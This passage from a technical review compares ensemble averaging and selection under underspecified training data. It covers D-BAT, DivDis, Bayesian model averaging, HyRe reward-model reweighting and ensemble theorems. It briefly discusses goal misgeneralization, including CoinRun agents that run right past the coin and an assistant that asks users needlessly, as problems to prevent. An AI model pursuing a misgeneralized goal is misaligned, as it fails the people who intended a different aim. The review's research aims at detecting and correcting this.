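Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, reached a similar method from a worst-case argument. Suppose h₁ is an ordinary trained model. Nobody can measure its error on target data without labels, but it is possible to ask how large that error could be. Pagliardini and colleagues assume that at least one rule is optimal for both the training data and the target data. That rule must be among those that fit the training data, so

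error of h₁ on target data ≤ the largest disagreement, on target data, between h₁ and any rule h₂ that fits the training data

This suggests training h₂ to fit the labeled examples but otherwise disagree with h₁ as much as possible. Their disagreement gives a rough estimate of how wrong h₁ might be. This training also places the second member far from the first. With enough members spread across the space of solutions, the intended hypothesis should be close to one of them.

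If two members disagree on every target input of a two-class task, the better one is guaranteed only to do at least as well as guessing. Each is right exactly where the other is wrong, so their accuracies add up to 100% and the better one is right at least half the time. Any higher accuracy depends on whether the second member finds a sensible rule by which to disagree.

Their method, D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training), trains the members in sequence. The first learns in the ordinary way. The second learns from the same labeled data, with an added penalty on each unlabeled input of

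−log(p₁q₀ + p₀q₁)

where p₁ and p₀ are the first member's probabilities for the two classes and q₁ and q₀ are the second's. The sum in brackets is the probability that the two would differ if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. If the first member gives the cow on sand a 0.05 chance of being a cow and the second does the same, the penalty is about 2.35. If the second gives 0.95 instead, the penalty falls to 0.10. Pagliardini and colleagues found training both members together unstable, and it could lose the simplest solution. They wanted to keep that one, since nobody knows in advance whether the simple feature is the misleading one.

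They also prove that the method works in an idealized case where color and shape both match the label perfectly in training, the first member relies on color, and the unlabeled data consist only of mismatched combinations, in equal numbers. The second member must then rely on shape.

D-BAT did well in experiments close to this case. On digits whose color revealed the label in training but was random in the test, an ordinary model scored 12.3% and the better D-BAT member scored 90.2%. On images that joined a digit to a car or truck, their scores were 50.0% and 73.3%. This 23-point advantage shrank to 8 points when the unlabeled images showed frogs, cats and other things instead of cars and trucks.

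D-BAT's members can serve either purpose. Pagliardini and colleagues propose averaging their probabilities or, when some labels from the new situation are available, selecting one member. For the datasets with a perfect shortcut they report no averages, so the tests in which the members' rules conflict most sharply offer no comparison of the two uses. They do report both for three more realistic datasets, with two members in each ensemble:

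| Test | Source of unlabeled images | Ordinary ensemble, averaged | D-BAT, averaged | D-BAT, better member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Same mix as the test | 85.8% | 87.5% | 88.7% |
| Camelyon17 (tumors) | Test hospital | 80.9% | 91.9% | 93.1% |
| Camelyon17 (tumors) | Another hospital | 80.9% | 85.9% | 88.8% |
| Office-Home (everyday objects) | Test domain | 52.0% | 52.7% | 51.1% |
| Office-Home (everyday objects) | Another domain | 53.9% | 54.5% | 51.7% |

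The "better member" is the one with higher accuracy on a labeled validation set, not necessarily the second one trained. The validation images came from outside the training distribution, so this is selection in the full sense.

Selecting beat averaging by 1.2 to 2.9 points on the birds and tumors, but lost by 1.6 to 2.8 points on the everyday objects in Office-Home. This is plausibly because the first two tasks contain a strong misleading cue. The background matches the bird in 95% of Waterbirds training images, and tissue slides differ from hospital to hospital. Office-Home has 65 kinds of object and no single such cue. With unlabeled images from its test domain, averaging two ordinary networks improved on one by 1.6 points, and averaging two D-BAT members improved on the better one by the same amount. That looks like the usual effect of averaging, in which the members' errors partly cancel.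 However, the gaps are small, each figure averages only three to six training runs, and the experiment wasn't designed to settle this question.

Another benefit of averaging disagreeing members is that the average is less confident where they conflict. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ordinary and D-BAT ensembles of four models on five classes of CIFAR-10, then tested them on images from a different collection. The ordinary ensemble often gave its answer a probability above 0.9, while most of D-BAT's probabilities were below 0.7. D-BAT was slightly less accurate on the familiar classes, at 91.2% against 92%. Even when the average is useless as an answer, its low confidence is a useful warning that the members have fitted the data differently.

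### How much depends on the unlabeled data

The two methods define diversity in incompatible ways, and Pagliardini and colleagues argue that mutual information is the wrong measure. In their version of the toy problem with points on a plane, every unlabeled point is a conflict input. The vertical and horizontal lines assign opposite labels to all of these points, so their mutual information is at its maximum. A method that minimizes mutual information will therefore avoid the pair it should find and settle on a diagonal line instead.

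Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, showed that D-BAT and DivDis succeed on different mixes of unlabeled data. They proved this for the toy problem, assuming that the first member has learned the misleading rule and using a version of DivDis that trains its members in sequence. When the misleading rule is wrong on every unlabeled input, D-BAT finds the intended rule and DivDis finds the diagonal. When the misleading rule is right on half of them, DivDis finds the intended rule and D-BAT fails.

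The cow example shows why D-BAT fails on the even mix. Half the unlabeled pictures now show cows on grass and camels on sand, where the animal rule and the background rule agree. D-BAT penalizes that agreement, although members must agree on such pictures to fit the training labels. In the toy problem, the second member became the inverse of the first and misclassified the training data.

Benoit and colleagues then varied the mix on the images that join digits to vehicles. Accuracy fell by up to 30 points as the mix moved away from each method's best point, and changing the number of members or the strength of the penalty did not recover the lost accuracy. The 82.4% on Waterbirds-CC reflects the best case for DivDis, because the unlabeled images had birds and backgrounds evenly mixed. Developers usually won't know the mix for a new task, because measuring it requires knowing the intended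 answers. Benoit and colleagues suggest estimating the mix and blending the two penalties to match, or collecting unlabeled data with a chosen mix.

The choice of network matters nearly as much. Benoit and colleagues tried many combinations of architecture and pretraining (a network's earlier training on other images). On Waterbirds-CC and Office-Home, the best combination beat the second best by 10 to 20 points. No combination was best on both datasets, and ImageNet accuracy did not reliably predict which would do well.

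Adding more members did not help either. With the second-best network on Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT's worst-group accuracy was 57.1% with both two and five members. DivDis stayed around 50% and did worse when the number of heads grew to 64. These figures assume a perfect choice among the members, so better labels could not have raised them, because the ensemble did not contain the intended hypothesis.

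A second theorem explains why extra members may add so little. If two unlabeled pictures show a cow on sand and a camel on grass, the correct answers are "cow, camel", and three wrong pairs of answers remain: "cow, cow", "camel, camel" and "camel, cow". Any two of these agree on at most one picture, so they count as diverse, yet none gets more than one picture right. Benoit and colleagues prove that for any number n of unlabeled inputs in a two-class task, there is a set of 2n − 1 hypotheses in which any two agree on at most half the inputs and none is right on more than half.

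A flexible network can represent all these useless hypotheses. When DivDis or D-BAT works with only two members, it must be because the network is already biased toward rules that make sense to people, such as recognizing the bird. Benoit and colleagues showed that this help is fragile by holding the training data fixed and changing only the unlabeled images. With one set of images, D-BAT scored 89.2% using a simple fully connected network and 56.7% using ResNet18, a standard image network. With another set, the scores were 55.4% and 77.0%.

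I take this to be the most serious objection to selection as a general method.

DivDis and D-BAT don't require a developer to list the rival hypotheses in advance, but the developer must find unlabeled data and a network that together produce the intended one.

### Selecting a goal

The same approach can apply to goals. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tested it on the game in which agents learn to run right instead of fetching the coin. The method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), is a proprietary product of Aligned AI, so the results are a developer's claims about an algorithm that outsiders cannot inspect.

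After the usual training, the agent explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, received no reward there, and saved what it saw in the first 50 time steps of each. ACE used these observations to produce two candidate reward functions, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand side and the other to getting the coin. Armstrong and colleagues had one agent pursue the average of the two rewards. For a second agent, a person looked at two images, each typical of a high score under one candidate, and picked the one that showed the real aim. That agent then trained further on the new levels, using the chosen reward function in place of real rewards.

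| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of the two rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE, one reward selected by a person | 71.70% |

Selection did 6.28 points better than averaging, using a single bit of human input. Averaging also did better than the ordinary agent, which may seem odd after the example of the cow on sand. But an agent can often pursue two goals in turn, by fetching the coin and then running on to the right, which isn't possible when labelling a photograph of a cow.

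The selected agent may have outperformed the ordinary one partly because it had extra practice on levels with moved coins. It still missed the coin in 28% of levels. Armstrong and colleagues report no score for an agent trained on real rewards with the coin in random places, so it is unclear how many of those misses came from pursuing the wrong goal and how many from playing badly.

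## The case for weighting the members or asking a person

A deployed system has to respond to conflict inputs even before anyone supplies the new information needed to select the right hypothesis. One option is to keep every member, weight each by the evidence for it, and act cautiously while that evidence is weak.

### Hedging when there is nobody to ask

Suppose two rival hypotheses are equally likely to be the intended one. On a conflict input, one outputs 1 and the other outputs 0, and the system is scored by squared error. If the system picks one hypothesis, its error is either 0 or 1, so its expected error is 0.5. If it outputs the mean, its error is 0.25 whichever hypothesis is right, which is half as much.

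The same calculation works for unequal odds. If the right answer is 1 with probability p and the system outputs q, its expected squared error is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

This is smallest when q = p, where it equals p(1 − p). More generally, the Bayesian prediction under squared error is the mean of the models' predictions, weighted by each model's probability (Le and Clarke, 2022, *Model Averaging Is Asymptotically Better Than Model Selection For Prediction*).

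Picking the likelier rival has an expected error of 1 − p. At p = 0.9, that error is 0.10, compared with 0.09 for the weighted mean, so hedging helps much less once the evidence clearly favors one rival.

The argument also depends on squared error. If the system must answer "cow" or "camel", a mean of 0.5 gives it no basis for choosing, and either answer is wrong half the time. In some tasks the average is worse than either member's answer. If one member steers a boat to the left of a rock and another to the right, the average course hits the rock.

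Hedging is the best choice only while there is nobody to ask. Over 100 conflict inputs, the equal-weight mean has a total error of 25. With only two rivals, one reliable label on the first of those inputs would identify the right one and avoid nearly all of that error.

### Bayesian model averaging

Bayesian model averaging calculates the weights from data. Monteith, Carroll and colleagues, in *Turning Bayesian Model Averaging Into Bayesian Model Combination*, describe a common version for classifiers. It assumes that each label is wrong with a small probability ε, so a member that matches r of n labels gets a weight proportional to

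(prior probability) × (1 − ε)ʳ × εⁿ⁻ʳ

When every cow in the training data stands on grass and every camel on sand, the animal rule and the background rule both match all the labels, so the formula multiplies their priors by the same number. If the priors are equal, the two members' probabilities of "cow" for a cow on sand, 0.95 and 0.05, still average to 0.5.

With ε = 0.05, one label for a cow on sand moves the odds to 19 to 1 in favor of the animal rule and raises the output for the next cow on sand to about 0.9. A second label moves the odds to 361 to 1, which in practice selects the animal rule.

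Minka (2002) therefore calls the method "soft model selection" in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*. The method assumes that exactly one of the hypotheses generated all the data, and it spreads the weight only because limited data can't show which one. Minka was responding to Domingos, who was surprised that Bayesian averaging did worse in benchmark tests than other ways of combining models. Minka argues that the only mistake was treating it as a way of combining models.

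Minka's counterexample uses points on a plane and three overlapping circles. A point belongs to class "o" if it lies inside at least two of the circles, and to class "x" otherwise. Each circle is also a hypothesis, which predicts "o" for points inside it and "x" for points outside it. A point inside the top circle alone is an "x", so only the top circle is wrong. A point inside the other two circles but outside the top one is an "o", and again only the top circle is wrong. An equal vote of the three circles gives the right class for every point.

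Bayesian averaging gets worse at this task with more training data. The circles are not quite symmetrical, so the top one fits the data slightly better than the others, and Bayesian averaging gives it nearly all the weight as the data grow. The ensemble's accuracy therefore falls from perfect toward that of a single circle. Minka adds that the same would eventually happen with two hypotheses whose error rates were 20% and 19.99%.

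The weights can become lopsided even on small samples. Monteith and colleagues calculate that, on 100 examples, a classifier with 95% accuracy gets 17 times the weight of one with 94%. This rule would work badly for Jordan's image classifiers, whose test scores differed mostly by luck. At their accuracy of about 94.4%, each extra correct answer multiplies a network's weight by about 17. A network that happened to get ten more of 10,000 images right would get nearly two trillion times the weight of another, and the ensemble would lose the benefit of averaging.

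### Combinations as hypotheses

Minka proposes keeping the Bayesian method but changing the hypotheses. If the method assumes that a weighted combination of the circles generated the data, it can average over combinations instead of individual circles. With enough data, it then converges on the equal vote.

Monteith and colleagues tested this idea, which they call Bayesian model combination, with ensembles of ten decision trees. They gave each tree a raw weight of 1, 2 or 3, which makes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible combinations. They scored each combination by its fit to the data, as ordinary Bayesian averaging would score a single tree, and averaged the combinations' outputs, weighted by those scores. They compared this method with bagging and Bayesian averaging, which used the same ten trees, and with boosting, which trained its own trees and gave later ones more of the examples that earlier ones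 got wrong.

| Method | Average accuracy on 50 data sets |
|---|---|
| Single tree | 82.37% |
| Bayesian model averaging | 81.64% |
| Bagging | 82.79% |
| Boosting | 83.62% |
| Bayesian model combination | 83.93% |

A second version, which searched for good weights instead of stepping through a grid, reached 84.02%. Neither version's lead over boosting was statistically significant. Two of the 50 data sets account for about 70% of the gap between bagging and Bayesian averaging, so the gap is less general than the averages suggest. On one of them, Bayesian averaging scored 31.20% and bagging 60.04%.

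Another experiment by Monteith and colleagues is closer to the problem of rival hypotheses. They used a network that adds up the outputs of several grid-like layers, and they treated each layer as a member. For one task they chose a boundary that lined up exactly with a tile edge in one layer, so that layer could reproduce the true rule perfectly, while every other layer had to make some mistakes. Bayesian averaging had an error of 0.006 on this task, against 0.071 for bagging. On the other five tasks it either roughly matched bagging or did worse, with an error of 0.270 against 0.109 on a wavy surface.

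So the choice between the two Bayesian methods depends on whether the right hypothesis is one of the members or lies between them. In the circle problem it lies between them, and as Dietterich points out, a combination can express a rule that none of its members can. In the cow and camel problem, the designers meant one rule, and a blend of "read the animal" and "read the background" does not approximate it. Monteith and colleagues call cases that need selection "rare", which may well be true of the benchmark data sets they used. But underspecified data produce such cases whenever one member has learned the intended hypothesis. If none has, Bayesian averaging will still end up favoring whichever member fits the new labels best.

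### Is averaging better than selecting?

The title of Le and Clarke's paper seems to settle the question in favor of averaging. Their theorems cover six methods for predicting numbers, including Bayesian averaging, bagging and random forests. The central results show that, as data accumulate, an average with suitable weights predicts no worse than any model in it.

A method that fits the weights to data can give all the weight to a single model. The best set of weights therefore can't do worse than the best single model, and with enough data the fitted weights approach the best ones. This supports learning the weights but not making them equal.

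For Bayesian averaging, Le and Clarke assume that one of the listed models is true. They prove that its weight tends to one and every other weight tends to zero, so the average eventually predicts as well as the true model because it converges to that model. They acknowledge that the weights do "model selection more than model approximation", so in this case their theorem compares hard selection with gradual selection.

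The proof also requires any two models to differ by at least a fixed amount at every input, which excludes underspecified data, where rival models agree on the training inputs. Le and Clarke note that the weights would converge under a weaker condition, but no weaker condition would let the weights separate models that agree on every training input.

The largest question they leave open is which models to include. They suggest that for the average to outperform well-chosen single models, the truth should probably lie near the middle of the models' range, not at the edge or outside it. Sampling error scatters members around the truth in this way, but with rival hypotheses, the intended rule may be at one end of the range.

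### Reweighting with a few new labels

*Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) introduces HyRe (Hypothesis Reweighting), which keeps all the ensemble members and gives them Bayesian-style weights. The members may represent different people's preferences. Lee and Finn, who both worked on HyRe, had earlier developed DivDis, which keeps only one head.

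They tested it mainly on reward models, which score a chatbot's possible replies so that training can favor the ones people prefer. Developers usually train a reward model on the pooled choices of many people. One person may prefer a short answer and another a thorough one, so several ways of scoring replies can fit those choices.

HyRe puts 100 small heads on top of a shared network and trains them all on the same pooled preferences. Each head includes a fixed network with random weights, and adding that network's output to the head's own helps keep the heads different. Unlike DivDis, HyRe does not penalize the heads for agreeing. The heads add only 0.03% to the size of a two-billion-parameter model.

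When the model meets a new user or kind of task, someone labels a few examples by saying which of two replies is better. If head k makes Lₖ mistakes on them, its weight becomes

wₖ = exp(−Lₖ) / Σⱼ exp(−Lⱼ)

Each mistake divides a head's weight by e, about 2.72. Three heads with zero, one and three mistakes get weights of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. No network needs retraining, and the examples need to pass through the model only once.

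HyRe shifts weight much less for each mistake than Bayesian averaging with ε = 0.05, which cuts a member's relative weight by a factor of 19. HyRe's smaller factor corresponds to assuming that about 27% of labels are wrong. With the animal and background members, labeling one picture of a cow on sand would shift the weights only to 0.73 and 0.27, and the output for the next such picture would be 0.71.

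This caution appears to help. Lee and colleagues also tried weights based on cross-entropy, which penalizes a confident mistake without limit. On questions a chatbot should decline, ten labels raised accuracy from 58.6% to 71.3% when HyRe based the weights on the number of mistakes, but only to 62.3% when it used cross-entropy. They attribute the difference to the fact that, under cross-entropy, a single odd example can reduce a good head's weight to almost nothing.

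### What a few labels achieved

The main test was RewardBench, a suite of 27 data sets for measuring how often a reward model gives the better of two replies the higher score. Label counts in the table are per data set, and all other figures are percentages.

| Method | Model with 2 billion parameters | Model with 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 88.4 | 94.0 |
| Uniform average of 100 heads | 87.1 | 94.0 |
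| HyRe, 1 label | 86.5 | 94.3 |
| HyRe, 5 labels | 88.5 | 94.7 |
| HyRe, 10 labels | 89.7 | 95.0 |
| Best single head, chosen on the test set | 91.8 | 96.4 |
| Best weights, chosen on the test set | 93.1 | 97.2 |

On the smaller model, the uniform average was 1.3 points worse than the original and 4.7 points worse than the best head. The best head's score is somewhat inflated, because choosing among 100 heads using the test answers selects partly for luck. The gap still suggests that the heads differed in useful ways that were lost in the uniform average.

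Ten labels per data set closed 2.6 of the 6 points between equal weights and the best weights. HyRe then scored 1.3 points above the original model, which had no labels from the test tasks. On difficult chat questions, however, HyRe scored 74.7%, below the original's 77.2%. With five labels, HyRe barely matched the original's overall score, and with one it did slightly worse than equal weights. One label did help in the larger model and in an older two-billion-parameter model, but it is weak grounds for abandoning equal weights.

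To test whether it would be better to choose only the head with the fewest mistakes, Lee and colleagues replaced exp(−Lₖ) with exp(−Lₖ/τ). A small τ puts almost all the weight on the heads with the fewest mistakes, and a large τ keeps the weights nearly equal. They used the smaller model and averaged over several RewardBench data sets.

| Setting | 1 label | 20 labels |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.01, near-hard selection | 92.88% | 92.90% |
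| τ = 1, HyRe's default | 92.73% | 93.72% |
| τ = 10, nearly equal weights | 92.40% | 92.85% |

Near-hard selection gained almost nothing from 19 extra labels, while the default gained about a point, probably because some of the 100 heads will do well on 20 examples by chance. Soft weights reduce this risk by relying on many good heads, and they also average away some of the heads' separate errors. After 20 labels, the weights were as spread out on average as if about 43 heads had shared them equally. This number was about 76 on a set of C++ programming tasks, where the heads mostly agreed, and about 22 on a set of deliberately misleading questions.

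This is good evidence for weighting the members rather than selecting one when there are many members and few labels. It doesn't directly apply to two heads with sharply different rules, as in DivDis, where one well-chosen label may identify the better head.

Choosing carefully which examples to label mattered less here than it did for DivDis. With one label, picking the example on which the weighted ensemble was least certain gave 84.3% accuracy, and picking one at random gave 85.3%. With 40 labels, picking the least certain examples gave 89.8% and random picks gave 88.8%. The ensemble can be uncertain because its heads have learned different rules or because the example is hard for all of them.

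### What reweighting cannot recover

HyRe can only redistribute weight among the heads it has. This limit shows most clearly on a dataset of human choices between chatbot replies, with one part about helpfulness and another about harmlessness. These aims often conflict, since the most informative answer to a dangerous question may be the most harmful. HyRe found no head or blend of heads that came close to matching the harmlessness preferences. The uniform average was 50.9% accurate on the harmlessness choices, and HyRe reached 57.7% after using harmlessness labels. A model whose parameters were trained further (fine-tuned) on those labels reached 73.3%, but its accuracy on helpfulness fell to 32.1%, compared with 64.2% for HyRe.

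The results on tasks other than preferences were mixed. On the Camelyon17 tumor slides, HyRe raised accuracy from 71.5% to 75.2%, although results varied by several points between runs. With 4 or 8 labels, it did better than fine-tuning, but fine-tuning overtook it as the number of labels increased. Lee and colleagues then tried four more data sets from WILDS, the collection that includes Camelyon17 and tests models under realistic changes between training and use. These data sets covered toxic comments, product reviews, satellite images and wildlife photographs, and HyRe did not beat the uniform average on any of them.

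Lee and colleagues offer two explanations. The ensemble may contain no member that suits the new situation, or the new data may leave the task about as open as the training data do, so that labels have little ambiguity to resolve. Developers would need more varied members in the first case and should keep the uniform average in the second. The reported scores don't distinguish between the two explanations.

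### Asking about the input itself

HyRe uses labels collected before the model makes its predictions. A system can also keep several hypotheses during use and ask a person whenever they conflict. Shah and colleagues suggest this as a way to prevent goal misgeneralization. Ideally, the hypotheses would include every function that does well on the training data, represented, for example, by an ensemble. They list the idea as a research direction and report no test of it.

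Their example of a flight-booking assistant, which they use to illustrate goal misgeneralization, shows how deferral might work. The assistant scores each flight by a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops, and whether it flies at night. Alice likes cheap flights, strongly prefers not to stop, and dislikes flying at night, so her weights are −1, −5 and −3. The assistant has seen her choose twice, and both times she took the only non-stop flight, which flew at night. Weights of 1, −5 and 2 explain those choices equally well, but they describe someone who likes expensive night flights.

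If the options are now a cheap daytime flight and an expensive night flight, both non-stop, Alice's weights favor the daytime flight and the rival weights favor the night flight. An assistant with only the rival weights would confidently book the wrong flight, while one that kept both sets could ask Alice. If she chose the daytime flight, her answer would rule out the rival weights but would not show how much she would pay to avoid flying at night, so the assistant might have to ask again.

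The hedging calculation gives a rough rule for when to ask a person. Suppose that loss is squared error, a wrong answer has a loss of 1, and each question to a reliable person adds a penalty of 0.1. The weighted mean has an expected loss of p(1 − p), which exceeds 0.1 until the likelier rival reaches a probability of about 0.89, so asking is better than hedging below that level. An answer that also helps with later inputs is worth more, which justifies asking sooner. A system that discards members when answers prove them wrong should need fewer questions over time.

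### The costs of asking

Shah and colleagues name three difficulties: the method requires a lot of computing, the system is too cautious if it acts only when every function agrees, and it depends heavily on the prior if it uses Bayesian averaging instead.

Requiring unanimity means asking the person much more often as the ensemble grows. If 100 members have all learned the intended rule, but each errs on a random 1% of inputs, at least one will dissent on 63% of inputs. The person then has to answer most of them, even though a majority vote would almost never be wrong. With ten members, the person would have to answer only about 10%. Adding members therefore makes this kind of deferral less useful, although it helps an average.

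Representing every function that fits the training labels would be worse still. A flexible network can fit those labels and give almost any answer on other inputs, as Benoit and colleagues showed with their large sets of useless hypotheses. The functions would therefore disagree on nearly every new input, and the system would ask a person about nearly everything it had not already seen.

Too many questions can defeat the purpose of automating a task. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, the intended goal was for Gopher to evaluate an expression with as little user interaction as possible, so prompting the user for the value of 6 before adding 6 and 2 was itself a failure.

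A developer can reduce the number of questions by having the system ask only when the dissenting members hold at least, say, 5% of the weight. This filters out isolated errors, but it can also filter out the intended hypothesis. Suppose 99 equally weighted members classify by background and one classifies by animal. When the image shows a cow on sand, the dissenting member holds only 1% of the weight, so the system doesn't ask and never gets the label that would have corrected the weights.

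The prior determines the outcome here, and in ordinary training nobody chooses it. It comes from how many members learn each rule, which depends on which rules are easiest for the network to learn. A low threshold for asking a person offers some protection if at least one member has learned the intended rule. But if every member has learned the same wrong rule, like the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin whatever their random seed, the members won't disagree and the person won't be asked.

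## Which averaging guarantees hold when members have learned different goals

The proofs behind averaging don't depend on why members differ, so they are easy to apply to an ensemble whose members have learned different rules. Some of the results still hold for such an ensemble, while others rely on a premise that is no longer true. Even the results that hold guarantee less than people tend to assume, as a small example shows.

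### A vote that loses to a random pick

A developer trains three members on pictures in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. Member A learns to classify by the animal, while B and C learn to classify by the background. All three are perfect on held-out pictures from the same source. The developer then runs them on 100 new pictures, 40 of which are conflict inputs (cows on sand and camels on grass).

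| | 60 ordinary pictures | 40 conflict inputs | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Member B | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Member C | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Average member | 60 | 13.3 | 73.3 |
| Majority vote | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The vote does worse than a randomly chosen member, which would get 73.3 pictures right on average. Wood and colleagues define the "diversity-effect" as the average member's error rate minus the ensemble's, and they note that it can be negative. Here it is 26.7 − 40, or −13.3 percentage points.

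*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a set of lecture notes, proves that a majority vote never has more than twice the error rate of the average member. This is because the vote can be wrong on a picture only if at least half the members are wrong on it, which is also the first lemma in *When are ensembles really effective?* (2023). In the example, the vote has 1.5 times the average member's error rate. The ratio is closest to 2 when the wrong side has a bare majority. If 51 of 101 members classified by the background, the average member would get about 20 of the 100 pictures wrong and the vote would get 40 wrong. If one of those 51 had learned the animal rule instead, the vote would get every picture right.

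Without conflict inputs, all five rows of the table would be equal. Each extra conflict input adds one error to the vote's total and an average of two-thirds of an error to each member's, but none to A's. The gap between the ensemble and its best member should therefore widen as the deployment data move away from the training data. Lee and colleagues saw this pattern in their work on HyRe.

### The same members under squared error

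The ensemble does better under squared error. For a cow on sand, the right output is 1 and the members answer 1, 0 and 0. Their average squared error is 6/9. Their mean is 1/3, which has a squared error of 4/9. The ambiguity term is 2/9, so the ambiguity decomposition holds exactly (6/9 − 2/9 = 4/9).

The best member's error is 0. The decomposition compares the ensemble mean's error only with the members' average error, so it gives no reason to expect an ensemble to beat *all* its members.

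The improvement from 0.667 to 0.444 may also make no difference in practice. If the system has to name the animal, an output of 1/3 for "cow" is rounded to "camel", which is the same mistake the vote makes.

More members can make things worse. Suppose one member has the intended rule and the other M − 1 all have the same rival rule. The mean output for the cow on sand is then 1/M, so

error of the mean = (1 − 1/M)²

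For comparison, the last column of the table shows 1/M, the expected error of the mean when the members' errors are independent noise with a mean of zero and a variance of 1.

| Members | Average member's error | Ambiguity | Error of the mean | Error of the mean, independent noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.10 |

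With ten members, averaging removes 90% of the noise but only 10% of the error from the rival rule. Krogh and Vedelsby explain that if an ensemble is strongly biased, its members implement very similar functions, so the ambiguity is small and the ensemble's error is essentially the average member's.

The error rises here because every added member has learned the rival rule. If a third of the members always had the intended rule, the error would stay at 0.444 whatever the ensemble's size. Still, an ensemble in which only one of many members has the intended rule is realistic, since ordinary training from different random starts tends to find the same easy rule.

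### Random mistakes do less harm than shared ones

Most of the vote's losses come from B and C relying on the same cue. If they instead answered conflict inputs at random and independently, the vote would fail only when both were wrong, so it would be right 75% of the time. With four such members alongside A, the vote would be right whenever at least two of the four agreed with A, which happens 68.75% of the time. When the other members all follow the background, the vote is always wrong in both cases.

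Random answers from B and C would raise the vote's score on the 100 pictures to 90, which is better than the average member's 86.7 but worse than A's 100. B and C would each be right on 80% of the pictures and err on different ones, so they would be accurate and diverse in Dietterich's sense. Dietterich calls those two properties necessary and sufficient for an ensemble to be more accurate than any of its members, but they are not sufficient when one member is much better than the others. Even if A were right on only a random 95% of all pictures, the vote would get about 89 right, still fewer than A alone.

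*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same ordering in a real test of 15 language models on multiple-choice questions. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the paper argues that no rule for combining the answers without labels can recover that knowledge.

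The experiment tested only one such rule, the majority vote, so it does not rule out the others. The 98.4% is a poor measure of what the models know, because fifteen independent blind guesses among four options would include the right one about as often. Correlated errors may not fully explain the vote's shortfall, since a strong model can be outvoted simply because most of the other voters are weaker. But the 87% is hard to reconcile with independent mistakes. The models did not share one underspecified training set, so this is evidence about shared errors in general rather than about rival rules.

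### What becomes of each theorem

The ambiguity decomposition and its extension to other error measures by Wood and colleagues still hold when members have learned different goals. Suppose three members give "cow" probabilities of 0.95, 0.05 and 0.05 for the cow on sand. Under cross-entropy, the matching way to combine them is the rescaled geometric mean, which is about 0.27. Its loss is 1.30, which is below the average member's loss of 2.01, as guaranteed, but far above the 0.05 loss of the member that classifies by the animal.

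Krogh and Vedelsby also used the decomposition to choose unequal weights. They estimated each member's error on held-out training examples, measured the members' disagreement on unlabeled inputs, and picked the weights that gave the lowest estimated ensemble error. This clearly improved their square-wave ensemble, whose inputs all came from the same source.

The method fails on the cows and camels. All three members have a held-out error of zero, so minimizing the estimate means maximizing the ambiguity on the new pictures. That gives half the weight to A and the other half to B and C together. The weights would be the same if the designers had meant the background rule, so they give no evidence about which rule the designers meant. The method also estimates the ensemble's squared error over the 100 pictures as −0.1. A squared error can't be negative, so the developer can at least tell that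 the held-out examples do not represent the new pictures.

#### Variance and covariance

Ueda and Nakano's formula, which splits the ensemble's error into bias, variance and covariance, also remains exact. Its implications depend on how the members came to learn different rules. Suppose each training run independently has a one-in-three chance of learning the animal rule. For a cow on sand, a member's expected output is 1/3, so the squared bias is 0.444, the variance is 0.222 and the covariance is zero. The expected error is 0.667 for one member, 0.519 for an ensemble of three, and still 0.444 for a very large ensemble.

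The variance disappears as members are added, but the bias does not. *Bias, Variance and the Combination of Least Squares Estimators* notes that the bias term depends only on the properties of single estimators. Here the bias comes from how often the training procedure learns the background rule, and more runs of the same procedure don't change that frequency.

Two other cases are possible. In the first, something common to all the runs, such as the order of the examples, decides which rule they learn, so every member of an ensemble learns the same one. The covariance then equals the variance, and the expected error stays at 0.667 for an ensemble of any size. In the second, each member's design determines which rule it learns. Brown and colleagues point out that two members trained on identical data can have different expected outputs because their architectures or training procedures differ.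 If A always learns the animal rule and B and C never do, the variance and covariance are both zero. The whole error of 0.444 is then bias, and retraining the same three designs would reproduce it.

#### Condorcet's theorem

Both premises of Condorcet's theorem, accuracy above one half and independent errors, can fail here. *When is the majority-vote classifier beneficial?* (2013) shows that the members can't be too weak on average, even when their correlation is well controlled. If both classes are equally common, the members must on average detect at least half the cows and mistake at most half the camels for cows. A, B and C meet this standard over the 100 pictures, where they detect 73.3% of the cows and mistake 26.7% of the camels for cows. They miss it on the conflict inputs, where the rates are 33.3% and 66.7%.

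The same paper warns against reading too much into Schapire's proof that weak classifiers can be turned into an arbitrarily accurate one, because the proof never implied that a plain majority vote would achieve this. Boosting, which grew out of that proof, would not help here either, because it relies on members' mistakes on the training data, and a member that classifies by the background makes none.

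*Odds Law* (2026) replaces the independence premise with a weaker one and gives a limit that applies here. Let p(S) be the probability that a voter is right in situation S. As the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate tends to the share of situations in which p(S) is below one half. If a third of training runs learn the animal rule, p(S) is 1/3 on every conflict input, and the vote's error tends to 40% on the example's mix of pictures. If 60% of runs learned the animal rule, the error would tend to zero. A large vote therefore follows whichever rule training produces more often, and voting helps a great deal if that rule is the intended one.

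The same paper calculates how correlation reduces the effective size of a committee. At a correlation of 0.1, the vote shares of a thousand members are about as stable as those of ten independent members. But this stability doesn't help an ensemble if the share of members voting for the right answer settles at one third.

#### Breiman's bound

Breiman's bound on the error of a random forest, ρ(1 − s²)/s², requires a positive strength s. If a third of the trees in a large forest classify by the animal and the rest by the background, only a third are right on conflict inputs. Measured on those inputs alone, s is 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, so the bound does not apply.

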